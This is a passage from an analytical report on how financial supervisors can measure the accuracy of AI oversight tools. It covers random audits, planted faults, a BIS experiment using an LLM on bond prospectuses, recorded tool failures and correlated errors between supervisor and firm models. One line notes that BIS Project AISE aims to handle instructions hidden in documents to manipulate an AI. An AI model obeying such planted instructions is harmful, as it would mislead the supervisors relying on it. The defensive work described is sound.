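Finding no breaches in a random sample limits how many the tool could have missed, but that limit can still be high. If a sample of n cases contains no breaches, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a sample of 1,000, the limit is 0.3%, which would allow for about 280 missed breaches and a recall as low as 61%. For a sample of 5,000, the limit would be about 57 missed breaches, and recall would be at least 89%.

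A supervisor can reduce the work by drawing more heavily from cases that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. Each case needs a known chance of selection, and the supervisor must weight the results by it, so that a breach found among cases with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten breaches. Low-scoring cases need some chance too, because the worst misses are those that the tool scores as entirely safe. An authority that oversees only a hundred banks can't draw a useful random sample of banks, but it can sample loans, trades or documents within them.

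Random audits also depend on how much the auditors catch. The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate part of the tax that people fail to pay, according to a GAO report quoted in The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper. From these audits, the IRS estimated that individual income tax was underreported by $145 billion a year for 2014–2016. GAO reports that the estimate rose to $278 billion when the IRS adjusted for what its examiners had probably overlooked. By the IRS's own estimate, its examiners found only about half of the underreported tax in the returns they audited, and the IRS had not analysed why.

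If auditors miss breaches equally often in flagged and unflagged cases, the estimate of recall is still about right. But they may well overlook the same breaches as the tool, particularly if the tool learned from their past work, and then the estimate will be too high. It helps to give auditors a mix of flagged and unflagged cases without saying which is which.

The IRS has since tried using AI to choose the returns for this sample, which could be efficient. But GAO found that the agency had not documented key components of the AI, and nobody can check the weighting without a record of how the AI selects returns.

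Financial oversight already makes some use of random selection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies, selects most of the audits it reviews by risk and some at random, according to its *Basics of Inspections*. In 2015 its chairman, James Doty, asked whether some randomisation could help the board infer how common poor audits were, as Whitehouse (2015) reported in Compliance Week. A supervisor that selects cases in a similar way could use the random ones to check its tool with little extra work.

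### Planted faults

Another way to estimate recall is to put known faults into the data and count how many the tool flags. Whoever planted the faults has the full list, so they know how many the tool missed.

Altman and colleagues did this by simulating an economy of people, companies and banks. Some of the simulated people earn money from crimes such as smuggling and extortion, and the software tracks that money through every later transaction. It labels all the laundering, which makes up about one in 800 transactions in one main type of data set and one in 1,750 in the other. However, simulated laundering can be too easy to detect. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025), whose project *AMLgentex* involved staff from two Swedish banks, argue that earlier simulations often left out uncertain labels, each bank's limited view of the payment network and launderers' efforts to avoid detection.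 They built a test suite that includes all three.

*Project Hertha*, run jointly by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, is the test closest to a public authority's work. It simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and 308 million payments over a year and planted 2,000 money laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of accounts were illicit, and every method had to flag exactly 1% of accounts. This rule makes the comparison fair. It also makes precision and recall roughly equal, because the number of flagged accounts is close to the number of illicit ones.

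Models that used only data from the payment system found 39% of the illicit accounts, while banks that each monitored their own customers found 44%. When the banks also received the payment system's findings, they found 12% more illicit accounts, or about 49% of the total. The best combination still missed about half of the illicit accounts, and about half of its flags were wrong.

Hertha also tested how well the models detect new kinds of criminal scheme, by training them on seven of the ten types and withholding the other three. On the three unfamiliar types, the payment system's findings improved detection by 26%. Models trained without confirmed past cases did far worse than those trained with them. This is discouraging for anomaly detection, which works without such cases.

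All of this evidence concerns payment monitoring, and the intended users were banks and payment operators, not supervisors. The simulation had no business accounts, and experts advised on what its schemes should look like. Recall on planted faults measures only how many of the faults somebody thought to plant are found, so it complements random audits but can't replace them.

Planting faults may be the more practical way to test tools that oversee firms' AI, because confirmed cases of biased models are scarce. A supervisor could take real loan applications, build several scoring models, and make some of them penalise a short domestic credit record by one, five or 20 percentage points. It could then measure how large the penalty must be before its tool flags the model, and how often the tool flags models without a penalty.

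### How accuracy figures go out of date

A tool can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. In a market crisis, honest firms also trade, lend and report in unusual ways, so the tool may flag more of them. If the false-positive rate in the earlier example doubled to 10%, the tool would produce 9,950 false alarms and its precision would fall from 8% to 4%. Staff would notice the extra work, but they would not notice a simultaneous fall in recall, which could happen if new kinds of misconduct looked different from the old ones or if firms had learned to avoid detection.

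The test data should come from a later period than the training data. In Project Hertha, the models were trained on the first nine months of the simulated year and tested on the last three. If the researchers had instead split all twelve months at random, the models would have learned from the same period they were tested on, and would probably have looked more accurate than they would be in real use. A good test result can also become outdated. GAO found that the IRS had not updated some risk scores in its audit-selection program since 2001.

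The tool can also change if an outside provider replaces the foundation model it runs on. Sometimes the rules change, and an answer that used to be correct becomes wrong, as happened in one case in the BIS's experiment with bond prospectuses.

### How an LLM compared ten banks' bonds with the rules

The BIS experiment (Perez-Cruz and colleagues, BIS Bulletin 134, August 2026) shows how these measures apply to an LLM. The bonds were Additional Tier 1 (AT1) instruments, which count towards a bank's capital because they can absorb losses. The bank can cancel their interest payments, and under severe stress the bonds convert into shares or lose their value. A bond's prospectus sets out exactly when this happens. If the wording differs from the capital rules, the bond may not absorb losses when the authorities need it to.

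Six of the ten banks were from the EU, three from the UK and one from Switzerland. The model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had to quote the matching passages from the prospectus and the rules and sort each difference into one of five types: the prospectus was narrower than the rule, was broader, left out part of it, was ambiguous, or contradicted it. In one case, the rule required a write-down without delay and within a month at most. One prospectus left out "without delay", and another left out the one-month limit.

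The five runs per bank produced 576 findings in total. After the researchers merged those that described the same difference, 193 remained:

| Number of runs in which the difference appeared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct differences | 56 | 31 | 27 | 34 | 45 |

The list for expert review contained the 79 differences that appeared in at least four runs. About two thirds of them concerned the conditions under which the bond starts to absorb losses. The other 114 differences, or 59% of the total, appeared in fewer than four runs.

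The cut-off is based on the assumption that a finding which recurs across runs is more likely to be worth an expert's time. This is reasonable up to a point, because requiring repetition filters out most occasional errors, but consistent errors can still reach the list. If runs differ only by chance, a misreading that the model makes in 30% of runs has a 3% chance of appearing in at least four runs out of five, while one that it makes in 90% of runs has a 92% chance.

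Real differences must pass the same filter. A difference that the model notices in half of its runs has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five runs, but only a 19% chance of appearing at least four times. *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*, by Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, illustrates the five types partly with examples that fell below the cut-off. The procedure ranks differences rather than deleting the rare ones, so experts could read further down the list. They would gain recall and probably lose precision, but nobody has measured either change.

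Recurrence therefore measures how consistent the model is, not whether it is correct. All five runs use the same model, so they are not independent checks. Research on LLMs in other subjects suggests that consistent mistakes are common enough to matter. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models science and trivia questions 15 extra times each and looked for wrong answers that never changed. Larger models made fewer mistakes that varied between attempts, but about as many unchanging ones, or slightly more. In one test, a method that looks for disagreement between answers scored 0.88 at detecting varying mistakes and 0.46 at detecting unchanging ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

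Newer models that reason step by step may be even more consistent when they are wrong. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On a set of difficult science questions with four options, for example, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so majority voting remained about as useful overall. For a supervisor, better models should therefore make fewer mistakes, but agreement between runs is less useful for detecting the mistakes that remain.

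In tests on medical knowledge, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's consistency on a concept did not predict where it made mistakes. None of these studies used capital rules or prospectuses, so their figures don't apply to the BIS experiment. They are still a good reason to have experts check a sample of differences from each level of recurrence, including those that appeared only once.

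### Credit Suisse and Yes Bank

Perez-Cruz and colleagues also tested the procedure on two banks whose bond wording was later disputed in court. One was Credit Suisse. Swiss rules required that AT1 bonds be able to absorb losses before the bank received public support, but the prospectus narrowed this to support that improved the bank's capital adequacy. In March 2023 the bank received emergency liquidity, and the Swiss regulator ordered it to write off AT1 bonds worth about CHF 16.5 billion. Bondholders disputed that emergency liquidity met the condition, and their case is ongoing. The LLM found the clause in all five runs and classified it as a narrowing of the rule.

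The second bank was Yes Bank in India. The prospectus for its 2013 bond said that shareholders had to bear losses before bondholders, as the rules then required. In 2015 the Reserve Bank of India dropped that requirement, and the bank's 2016 and 2017 bonds followed the new rules. When the authorities rescued the bank in 2020, the bank wrote off the two later bonds but not the one from 2013. The LLM compared all three bonds with the rules in force in 2020. In all five runs, it found a contradiction in the 2013 bond and reported none in the other two bonds.

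The later bonds are useful because they test for false alarms as well as misses. The 2013 bond complied with the rules when the bank issued it, so the flag is a false alarm if the authority is looking for breaches, but a success if it is looking for bonds that might behave unexpectedly in a crisis. An authority therefore has to define what counts as a real problem before it can calculate precision.

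A tool that catches only half of all such differences would still have a one-in-four chance of finding two out of two. The researchers also chose these cases because the wording had become important, which may make the differences easier to find than average.

### Whether the model read the text or remembered the case

Both disputes were public, so the LLM's training data might have included them. The researchers removed names, dates and other direct identifiers, but a model may recognise a document from its wording alone. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes earlier work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who asked an LLM for past economic and financial figures. The LLM often reproduced the figures almost exactly, even when they masked details or told it to respect a historical cut-off date.

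Perez-Cruz and colleagues therefore ran a second check, described in their annex. They rewrote the prospectus to match the rule, removing the difference between them, and ran the comparison again. Then they restored the prospectus and rewrote the rule to match it. This time they left the names in, so that any reliance on the model's memory would be more likely to show. For both banks, the model no longer reported the difference after either change.

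This is good evidence that the model was not simply repeating a famous dispute from its training data, but weaker evidence that it would have found the clause without prior knowledge of the case. A model trained on text about the Credit Suisse case might give extra weight to the words about public support and still report a difference only when there is one. Only a test on documents that the model can't have seen would rule this out.

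An earlier BIS experiment shows why researchers worry about memorisation. In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) gave GPT-4 a well-known logic puzzle in which two friends must work out the date of Cheryl's birthday from each other's statements about what they know. GPT-4 solved the original version in all three attempts. When the researchers changed the names and months but kept the logic the same, it gave a wrong answer in the first two attempts, and in the third it reached the right date without a valid argument. In both wrong attempts it mentioned May and June, which appeared only in the original.

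GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do. Perez-Cruz and Shin expected later models to solve the altered puzzle once their bulletin became part of the training data. The method is still useful, and it complements the check from 2026. The puzzle check tested whether the answer stayed the same when researchers changed details that should not affect it, while the prospectus check tested whether the answer changed when they changed the words that mattered. A supervisor can run both checks on its own tool with documents from its own files.

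The safest test uses cases whose answers nobody has published. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic statistics by asking models for their estimates before the official figures come out. A supervisor could run its tool on every new prospectus for a year and store the results, while experts review the same documents in full without seeing the tool's results. Comparing the two would show how many of the flagged differences matter and how many important ones the tool missed. The BIS experiment lacks both figures. Planting new differences in clean prospectuses would be quicker and would give a first estimate of the share of differences the tool catches.

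### Project AISE

Another BIS project, the Innovation Hub's *Project AISE* (AI Supervisory Enablement), could provide some of the missing numbers. It compares several designs for a supervisor's virtual assistant under identical conditions. The designs include machine-readable reports, databases of linked facts (knowledge graphs), calculations that always give the same answer, and AI models that write up findings within tight limits. All the data are synthetic, and the test cases come from the supervision of retail payments.

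This kind of comparison could save authorities a lot of money. If a fixed calculation finds as many problems as an LLM, a supervisor can use the calculation instead and explain each result more easily. The project also aims to deal with unsupported answers, results that nobody can reproduce, and instructions hidden in documents to manipulate the AI. Because the data are synthetic, the results should be more reliable for ranking designs than for predicting how accurate any of them would be on real firms.

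The project has no results to rely on yet. The BIS announced it in April 2025, according to *BIS* (2025), a notice from the law firm CMS. The project page, last updated in April 2026, lists it as ongoing and gives no accuracy figures.

### What evidence to collect before relying on a tool

How much evidence a supervisor needs depends on what it will stop doing because of the tool. If staff use the tool only to look for extra problems, on top of their normal inspections, a rough idea of its precision is enough to decide whether the flags are worth their time. A tool that determines which firms get no visit needs much more. Before using one, a supervisor should have:

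- The precision of the tool's flags at the real base rate, with the number of cases behind the figure and a written definition of what counts as a real problem.
- An estimate of recall from a random sample of unflagged cases, with its margin of error. The people who investigate the sample should not know what the tool concluded.
- Results on planted faults, broken down by type, including some types that the developers did not know about in advance.
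- Results on cases that are newer than the training data, with a date for the next test and a rule that any change of model, prompt or regulation brings it forward.
- A comparison with what staff find in the same number of hours without the tool, and with a simple rule or database query.

The supervisor should also check the figures separately for small firms, for each language and for each type of misconduct, because a tool can perform well on average but poorly in one of these categories. For example, a recall of 90% overall could mean 95% for large banks and 40% for small lenders.

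Tests of a tool meant to find problems in firms' AI have to use faults in AI models. High recall on late returns or missing clauses would not show that the tool can detect when a lender's model is biased against recent arrivals.

An authority that doesn't have this evidence yet can collect it by running the tool alongside its usual inspections for a year or two, without letting the scores affect who gets a visit. This costs more at first and delays the savings that probably justified buying the tool. But once the scores determine where inspectors go, the inspectors will stop seeing most of the cases that would show what the tool misses.

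## Recorded failures of supervisory tools

Hardly any supervisor has published evidence of that kind, so outsiders know about failures mainly from one well-documented trial, a set of interviews and a few official inventories. A tool may fail because its model is wrong, because its data are wrong or missing, because staff never use it routinely even though it works well enough, or because nobody acts on a correct flag. There are confirmed cases of the first three, but none involves a tool that examines a firm's AI.

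### An LLM that summarised worse than people

The clearest case of a model getting things wrong comes from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which oversees companies and financial services. According to its own account, quoted by interest.co.nz, ASIC hired Amazon Web Services (AWS) to run a trial from 15 January to 16 February 2024. The trial tested how well an LLM could summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms.

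The team tried several models and chose Llama2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, they gave it five submissions and asked for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers and context. People summarised the same material. Five ASIC employees scored both sets of summaries without being told that an AI had written some of them, although three said afterwards they had suspected it.

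Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that human summaries received 61 of 75 possible points (81%) and the LLM's received 35 (47%). The LLM did worse on every criterion. It missed key points, included incorrect information and emphasized odd details. The assessors generally agreed that it could create more work, because staff would have to check its facts or go back to the original. This is the most damaging finding for supervisors, who usually buy such tools to save time, because staff who have to check every line of a summary against a long submission save little.

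FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reported that ASIC never used the model in its regulatory work and shelved it straight after the pilot, so the failure was found early and did little harm. The result is also narrow, because the team spent only one week tuning the model and its prompts, and the sample was tiny. AWS noted that other promising models came out during the trial, and Llama2-70B is now more than three years old, so its scores are no guide to current LLMs. The trial's design is still useful, because blind scoring against human work would suit any summarising tool.

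Later evidence covers only how much supervisors use such tools. In the 2025 survey by Prenio, basic document tasks such as summarising and drafting made up most of the generative AI applications already in use. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists between 1,001 and 5,000 licences or users for summarising long reports. This level of use suggests that staff find newer models useful, but neither source compares the summaries with human ones. An authority could repeat the Australian trial with a current model in about a month.

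The ECB's disputed estimate of banks' loan losses doesn't count as a second case, because it is unclear whether the ECB's model used AI and whether it was wrong.

### Frozen accounts in Thailand

In September 2025, shop owners and street vendors across Thailand lost access to their bank accounts. The case shows how much harm false positives can do when a flag leads directly to a penalty, although it was not strictly a failure of a supervisory tool.

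The targets were "mule accounts", which criminals use to pass on stolen money. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) blamed a very broad rule under which the authorities froze every account that suspicious money had touched. Suppose stolen money goes from each of five mule accounts to ten different shops, and from each shop to ten different suppliers. Freezing only the mule accounts gives a precision of 100%. Freezing the shops' accounts as well brings the total to 55, of which 9% are mule accounts. Adding the suppliers' accounts brings it to 555, of which fewer than 1% are mule accounts. The tracing could be accurate at every step and still produce this result, because receiving stolen money is poor evidence of having helped to steal it.

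An official of the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, said that an average of 10,000 accounts a week were flagged as suspicious that month, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact on innocent merchants* (2025). Of 100 complaints to a hotline, only 11 led to an immediate release. The official attributed the low number to limits on verification, and many of the other 89 complainants may have been innocent too, so the share of accounts flagged wrongly is unknown.

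Long queues formed at cash machines as people rushed to withdraw their money. The central bank and the banks then agreed to hold only the suspect sum and to release innocent customers' accounts within one working day instead of three to seven days, as The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reported.

Thai PBS World's *Central bank seeks fix to wrongful freezing of accounts* attributes the freezes in Thailand to banks' suspicions about their customers, so the case doesn't belong in a count of failed supervisory tools. Reports of the freezes don't name an AI tool either. Thai banks share data on suspected mule accounts through a fraud registry, described by Fintech News Singapore, but it is unclear whether the registry flagged the frozen accounts.

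### Tools that ran short of data

Most of what is known about abandoned supervisory tools comes from one study by the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, *Peering through the hype* (Prenio, 2024). Prenio surveyed 32 authorities and interviewed eight of them about tools that had become essential and tools that had not. The study doesn't name the authorities behind the tools or give the costs, which probably made it easier for officials to talk about disappointments.

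One authority built a tool to analyse the minutes of board meetings so that supervisors could judge a board's culture and behaviour. The developers had only two and a half years of minutes, in varying formats, from a limited number of institutions. Many words in the local language had several meanings, and the developers struggled to define the key words for the tool to find. As a result, the tool could not capture the main ideas of the minutes, and it never became an established part of supervision.

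An LLM doesn't need a list of keywords, so it should cope better with ambiguous language. The LLM application for board minutes, mentioned earlier, may come from the same authority. According to Prenio, its main difficulty in 2025 was keeping such sensitive documents secure.

A few authorities had trouble with tools that monitored social media posts about financial firms. The tools were easy to build, but some platforms stopped allowing software to collect their posts. A supervisor can order a bank to submit a return, but it usually cannot order a social media company to provide data. A tool that depends on outside data can therefore stop working even when nothing is wrong with its model.

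Poor records can also make a data fault hard to trace. An earlier edition of the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists a tool that looks for outliers in deposit data. The Federal Reserve reported that no documentation existed on the maintenance, quality or intended use of the tool's training and evaluation data. This doesn't show that the tool was wrong, but if it started to miss outliers, staff would have trouble finding out whether the data were the cause.

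### Tools that staff did not take up

In the 2024 survey, 72% of authorities reported at least one successfully deployed tool, but only 53% had one that was indispensable to some part of their supervision. Several of the tools that Prenio describes didn't gain users.

One authority automated the drafting of internal working papers and letters to firms. Although the automated steps required no judgement, supervisors were slow to use the tool, and the authority attributed this to a lack of confidence in it. Another tool marked risks in documents that firms submitted. Developers had to adjust it for each new topic. Supervisors couldn't run it themselves, so they had to send their documents to a central data unit and wait for the results. An authority also created a "data lake", a single store for all its supervisory data. AI tools often depend on such a store, though it is not itself AI. Interest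 was greater than expected, but only the few people who knew a database query language could retrieve anything from it.

The tools that lasted mostly sped up work that staff already had to do. One uses machine learning to find loans that small banks have put in the wrong risk category. It can check a bank's whole loan portfolio much faster than staff could by hand, and the authority that uses it oversees so many small lenders that its staff now depend on it. By contrast, supervisors had never routinely read social media posts about banks, so even a tool that monitored these posts well gave them extra work.

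LLMs can remove some of these obstacles, for instance by letting staff query a database in plain English, but organisational obstacles can remain. In 2025 the recovery-plan application described earlier had no interface for supervisors, so a central team ran it and gave them the results in a spreadsheet. The title of Central Banking's *AI 'toys' must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) suggests that officials were still discussing the problem in November 2026.

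Planning may help authorities adopt these tools. BIS research found that authorities with institution-wide strategies for technology and data used about 20 more applications on average and had fewer difficulties designing and introducing them. The strategies may not be the cause, since an authority that cares about technology will probably have both a strategy and more tools. Every strategy in the 2024 survey covered experiments and development, but some left out how to introduce a finished tool to its users.

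The Federal Reserve's inventories allow a rare look at named tools over time. The 2025 edition lists 21 AI uses in its supervision division. Six were in use, six were in pilots and nine were still in development or acquisition. Eight of those nine also appear in the earlier edition, with starting dates no later than March 2022. Some of the slowest or most uncertain cases are:

| Tool | Purpose | Started | What happened |
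|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rating model | Sorts banks into high, moderate and low risk | October 2019 | Still a pilot in the 2025 inventory |
| Outlier detection | Finds anomalies in firms' data | June 2021 | Still in development |
| Bank examination quality control | Predicts bank performance, partly from news, as a check on examinations | January 2022 | Still in development |
| Entity name matching | Matches reported names to a database of legal entities | August 2022 | Retired in June 2024 |
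| Novel activities classification | Finds banks that resemble those with non-traditional business | July 2024 | Retired in September 2024, then listed as a pilot in 2025 |

None of these tools counts as a confirmed failure, because the Federal Reserve gives no reason for any of the delays or retirements. A long pilot could mean that a tool is inaccurate, that examiners don't want it, or that the budget went elsewhere. The risk rating model is the most interesting of them because it is meant to help decide which banks get a closer look. A similar model for small community banks went into use in October 2023, so the general approach can get past the pilot stage.

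### Warnings that nobody acted on

A correct flag is useless if staff ignore it. Suppose one tool flags 90% of real problems but supervisors act on only half of those flags, while another flags 60% and supervisors act on 80%. Supervisors would act on 45% of the problems with the first tool and 48% with the second, even though the second flags far fewer.

There is no confirmed case of staff at a financial supervisor ignoring a correct warning from an AI tool. The nearest examples come from ordinary human supervision. The US bank Signature Bank failed in March 2023 because of insufficient liquidity and weak risk management. A review for the FDIC's Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the FDIC had missed opportunities to downgrade the bank before it failed. Better software might have presented the evidence sooner, but Prenio notes that technology can't make supervisors willing to act.

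Such cases would also be hard to identify, because doing so would require a record of each flag, its date, who saw it and what they did next. GAO has criticised the FDIC for having no centralised tracking system in its supervision, according to Banking Dive. Without such a record, an investigator looking back after a bank's collapse may be unable to tell whether the tool gave no warning or staff ignored one.

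### What authorities have to disclose

American federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the 2025 form has no column for error rates or for whether the expected benefits materialised. The Federal Reserve's inventory describes each tool's purpose, expected benefits and outputs. Agencies must also complete a risk management section for high-impact uses, but the Federal Reserve classed none of its uses as high-impact and left that section blank. Its inventory includes the risk model for community banks, which helps determine how intensively examiners look at each bank.

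The 2025 edition of the form dropped the columns for the date an agency retired a tool and the state of the documentation for its training data. Readers now have to compare the 2025 list with the earlier one to notice that a tool is gone. For example, a tool that matched consumer information to the relevant regulations appears only in the earlier list. According to GAO, the OCC had not published an inventory by February 2025.

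Auditors have not documented failures of these tools either. The only recommendation in GAO's 2025 audit was that the NCUA expand its guidance on the models that credit unions use, because the existing guidance dated from 2016 and covered only models of interest-rate risk. This is a weakness in the oversight of firms' AI, but it concerns guidance rather than a supervisory tool. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2025) lists the use of AI among the central bank's management challenges, which means that the inspectors consider it important but does not mean that they have found a tool that failed.

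Inspectors can find more when they examine an agency's AI directly. The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that the department lacked required cybersecurity and governance controls for its AI, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. There appears to be no comparable public audit of a financial regulator's AI.

Details of the ASIC trial in Australia became public because a senator asked for them. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, had told a Senate committee in May 2024 that the LLM's output "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". According to Information Age, the AWS draft report that ASIC released after the senator's request stated that some summaries did contain misleading information.

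Invented content in a published document is another kind of error that outsiders might catch, because anyone can check whether a cited study exists. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated errors embarrassed governments. No such case at a financial supervisor has been confirmed. But supervisors keep most of their work on individual firms confidential, so the public would be much less likely to learn of an invented passage in an inspection file than of one in a published policy.

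### Why the list is so short

One explanation is that the tools rarely fail. But then authorities would have good results to show, and the American inventory rules don't prevent them from publishing accuracy figures. They may have reason to keep some figures secret, since a firm that knew what a tool missed could take advantage of it. That reason is much weaker for an abandoned tool, yet the Federal Reserve doesn't explain why it retires tools either.

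The other explanation is that authorities seldom publish failures, which the disclosure rules make more plausible. If 40 authorities each had one serious failure, and each failure had a 2% chance of becoming public, there would be a 45% chance (0.98^40) that none became public. If publication is this unlikely, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the tools are reliable.

Many authorities don't measure failure, so deliberate secrecy is probably not the main reason that few failures are recorded. In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents assessed whether their tools had been a success, and all of them reported at least one successful tool. Almost all of them measured how much a tool was used, but only a small minority counted the problems it had helped to find. A widely used tool could therefore count as a success even if it missed half of all breaches. The 28% that reported no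 successful tool appear to be the authorities that didn't assess their tools, so that figure isn't a count of failures.

The more favourable explanation is also partly true. Staff mostly weigh AI output alongside other information or choose whether to use it at all, so a tool can often be wrong without causing a visible disaster.

Tools that examine firms' AI have no recorded failures because almost no such tools are known to exist. None of the AI uses in the Federal Reserve's 2025 inventory tests a firm's model. The closest is a planned tool that would search companies' earnings calls for mentions of generative AI, and it belongs to the division that works on monetary policy, not the one that supervises banks.

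## What happens when supervisor and firm use similar models

The failures recorded so far each involve a single system. But even a supervisory tool that does well in tests can add little to oversight if it misses the same faults as the checks the firm has already run. This is the problem of circularity, in which a check adds little because the checker shares the model, data or assumptions of what it checks. Applied to supervisors' AI, the argument has four premises:

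1. Supervisors and firms build much of their AI on the same few foundation models.
2. AI systems built on the same or similar models tend to make mistakes on the same cases.
3. A supervisory tool will therefore tend to miss the faults that a firm's own AI has already missed.
4. A second check that tends to miss what the first one missed adds little.

If all four claims hold, there is little point in using AI to oversee firms' AI. There is good evidence for two of them, that supervisors and firms share providers and that similar models share mistakes. Models from rival companies also share many mistakes, so the problem is worse than the argument assumes. The other two claims are weaker, because a firm's AI often does a different job from the supervisory tool, and a second check can be worth having even if it repeats many of the first one's mistakes.

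The evidence on shared mistakes comes from programming experiments and from tests in which LLMs answer questions or grade answers. None of it comes from supervisors' tools or from tests of firms' models.

### Four things that supervisor and firm may share

In the most obvious case, the supervisor and the firm use the same model. For example, a bank might have an LLM draft the validation report for its credit model, and the authority might use the same LLM to review the report. If the LLM did not flag testing only on accepted borrowers as a flaw when drafting the report, it probably won't when reviewing it.

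A supervisor and a firm may instead use different models trained on the same data. If the invented lender's supervisor trained a scoring model on the same past loans, that model could also be biased against recent arrivals. Both models would then wrongly refuse the same applicants, even if they used different software.

A shared provider is the easiest of the four to count but the least informative about errors. One company may sell several different models, and two customers may use the same model for unrelated work. But all of a provider's customers are exposed to its outages, price rises and updates.

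The last thing supervisor and firm can share is a standard for what counts as a right answer. If inspectors have accepted validation reports like the lender's for years, a classifier trained on the inspectors' files will tend to accept them too. The lender's validators have probably also learned what inspectors accept. Supervisor and firm can therefore make the same mistake even if they share no technology, and buying a different model would not help.

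### How many use the same providers

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 342 financial firms and 130 regulators which companies' foundation models they used. Respondents could name more than one.

| Provider | Firms | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 48% |
| Google | 57% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 12% |
| Meta | 20% | 17% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 26% |
| No foundation model | 5% | 24% |

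Similar shares of regulators (65%) and firms (63%) had internal workflows built on external foundation models. Five providers accounted for over 80% of the models that respondents used. If regulators chose providers independently of the firms they oversee, a randomly chosen regulator and firm would both use OpenAI about 36% of the time (0.76 × 0.48).

These figures show that authorities and firms use the same providers, but not that their models make the same errors. An authority counts as an OpenAI user even if its staff only use a chatbot to draft speeches, and the survey does not link the models an authority uses for supervision to those its firms use for lending. Since none of the banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring, the overlap is more likely to matter for documents, software and customer service than for loan decisions. The quarter of regulators that use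 no foundation model do not share LLMs with firms, but they may still use the same training data and standard of correctness.

Most authorities could not find out how much their tools overlap with a particular bank's. The Cambridge Centre found that few regulators collect data on firms' dependence on outside AI providers, and nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

### The chance that both miss a fault

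How much a shared weakness matters is partly a question of arithmetic. Let p₁ be the share of faults that the firm's own check misses, and p₂ the share that the supervisory tool misses. The chance that both miss a given fault is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors, which equals the correlation ρ times the standard deviations of the two outcomes. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation ρ is 0 if the two checks' misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults.

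Suppose the firm's check and the supervisor's check each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both checks. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, that share rises to 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5.5%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Faults that both miss | Share of the firm's misses that the tool catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
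| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The claim that such a check "adds little" is therefore true only when the correlation is very high. At a correlation of 0.5, the supervisory tool still catches almost half of the faults the firm missed, which could easily justify its cost. The greater danger is that a supervisor becomes overconfident because it assumes the two checks fail independently. It would then expect 10 out of 1,000 faults to escape both checks, when the real number would be 55.

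The tool with the best test results may not be the best second check. By the same formula, a tool that misses 30% of faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the firm's, leaves 3% of faults undetected, compared with 5.5% for the tool that misses only 10% but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the firm's. An unrelated tool could miss more than half of all faults and still do as well as the correlated one.

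### Estimating what neither check found

Comparing two checks can also help a supervisor estimate how many problems both missed. Suppose that in a set of loan files the firm's check finds 60 confirmed problems, the supervisory tool finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The firm's check found 30 of the tool's 50, or 60%. If the checks are independent, it should have found about 60% of all the problems. It found 60, so there should be about 100 in total (60 / 0.6). Together the two checks found 80 different problems, so about 20 are still unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

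Correlated errors make this estimate too low. If both checks find the obvious problems and miss the subtle ones, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and each check looks more thorough than it is. Suppose there are 150 problems, and one check finds 60 and the other 50. If the checks were independent, about 20 problems would be on both lists. A correlation of only 0.29 would raise this to 30, and the supervisor would then believe that both checks had missed 20 problems when the true number was 70.

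The estimate is still useful as a minimum if both checks look for the same kinds of problem. If one mainly finds bias and the other mainly finds data errors, the overlap will be small and the estimate may be too high.

### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output when the versions disagree. The method would be extremely reliable if the versions failed independently.

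In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

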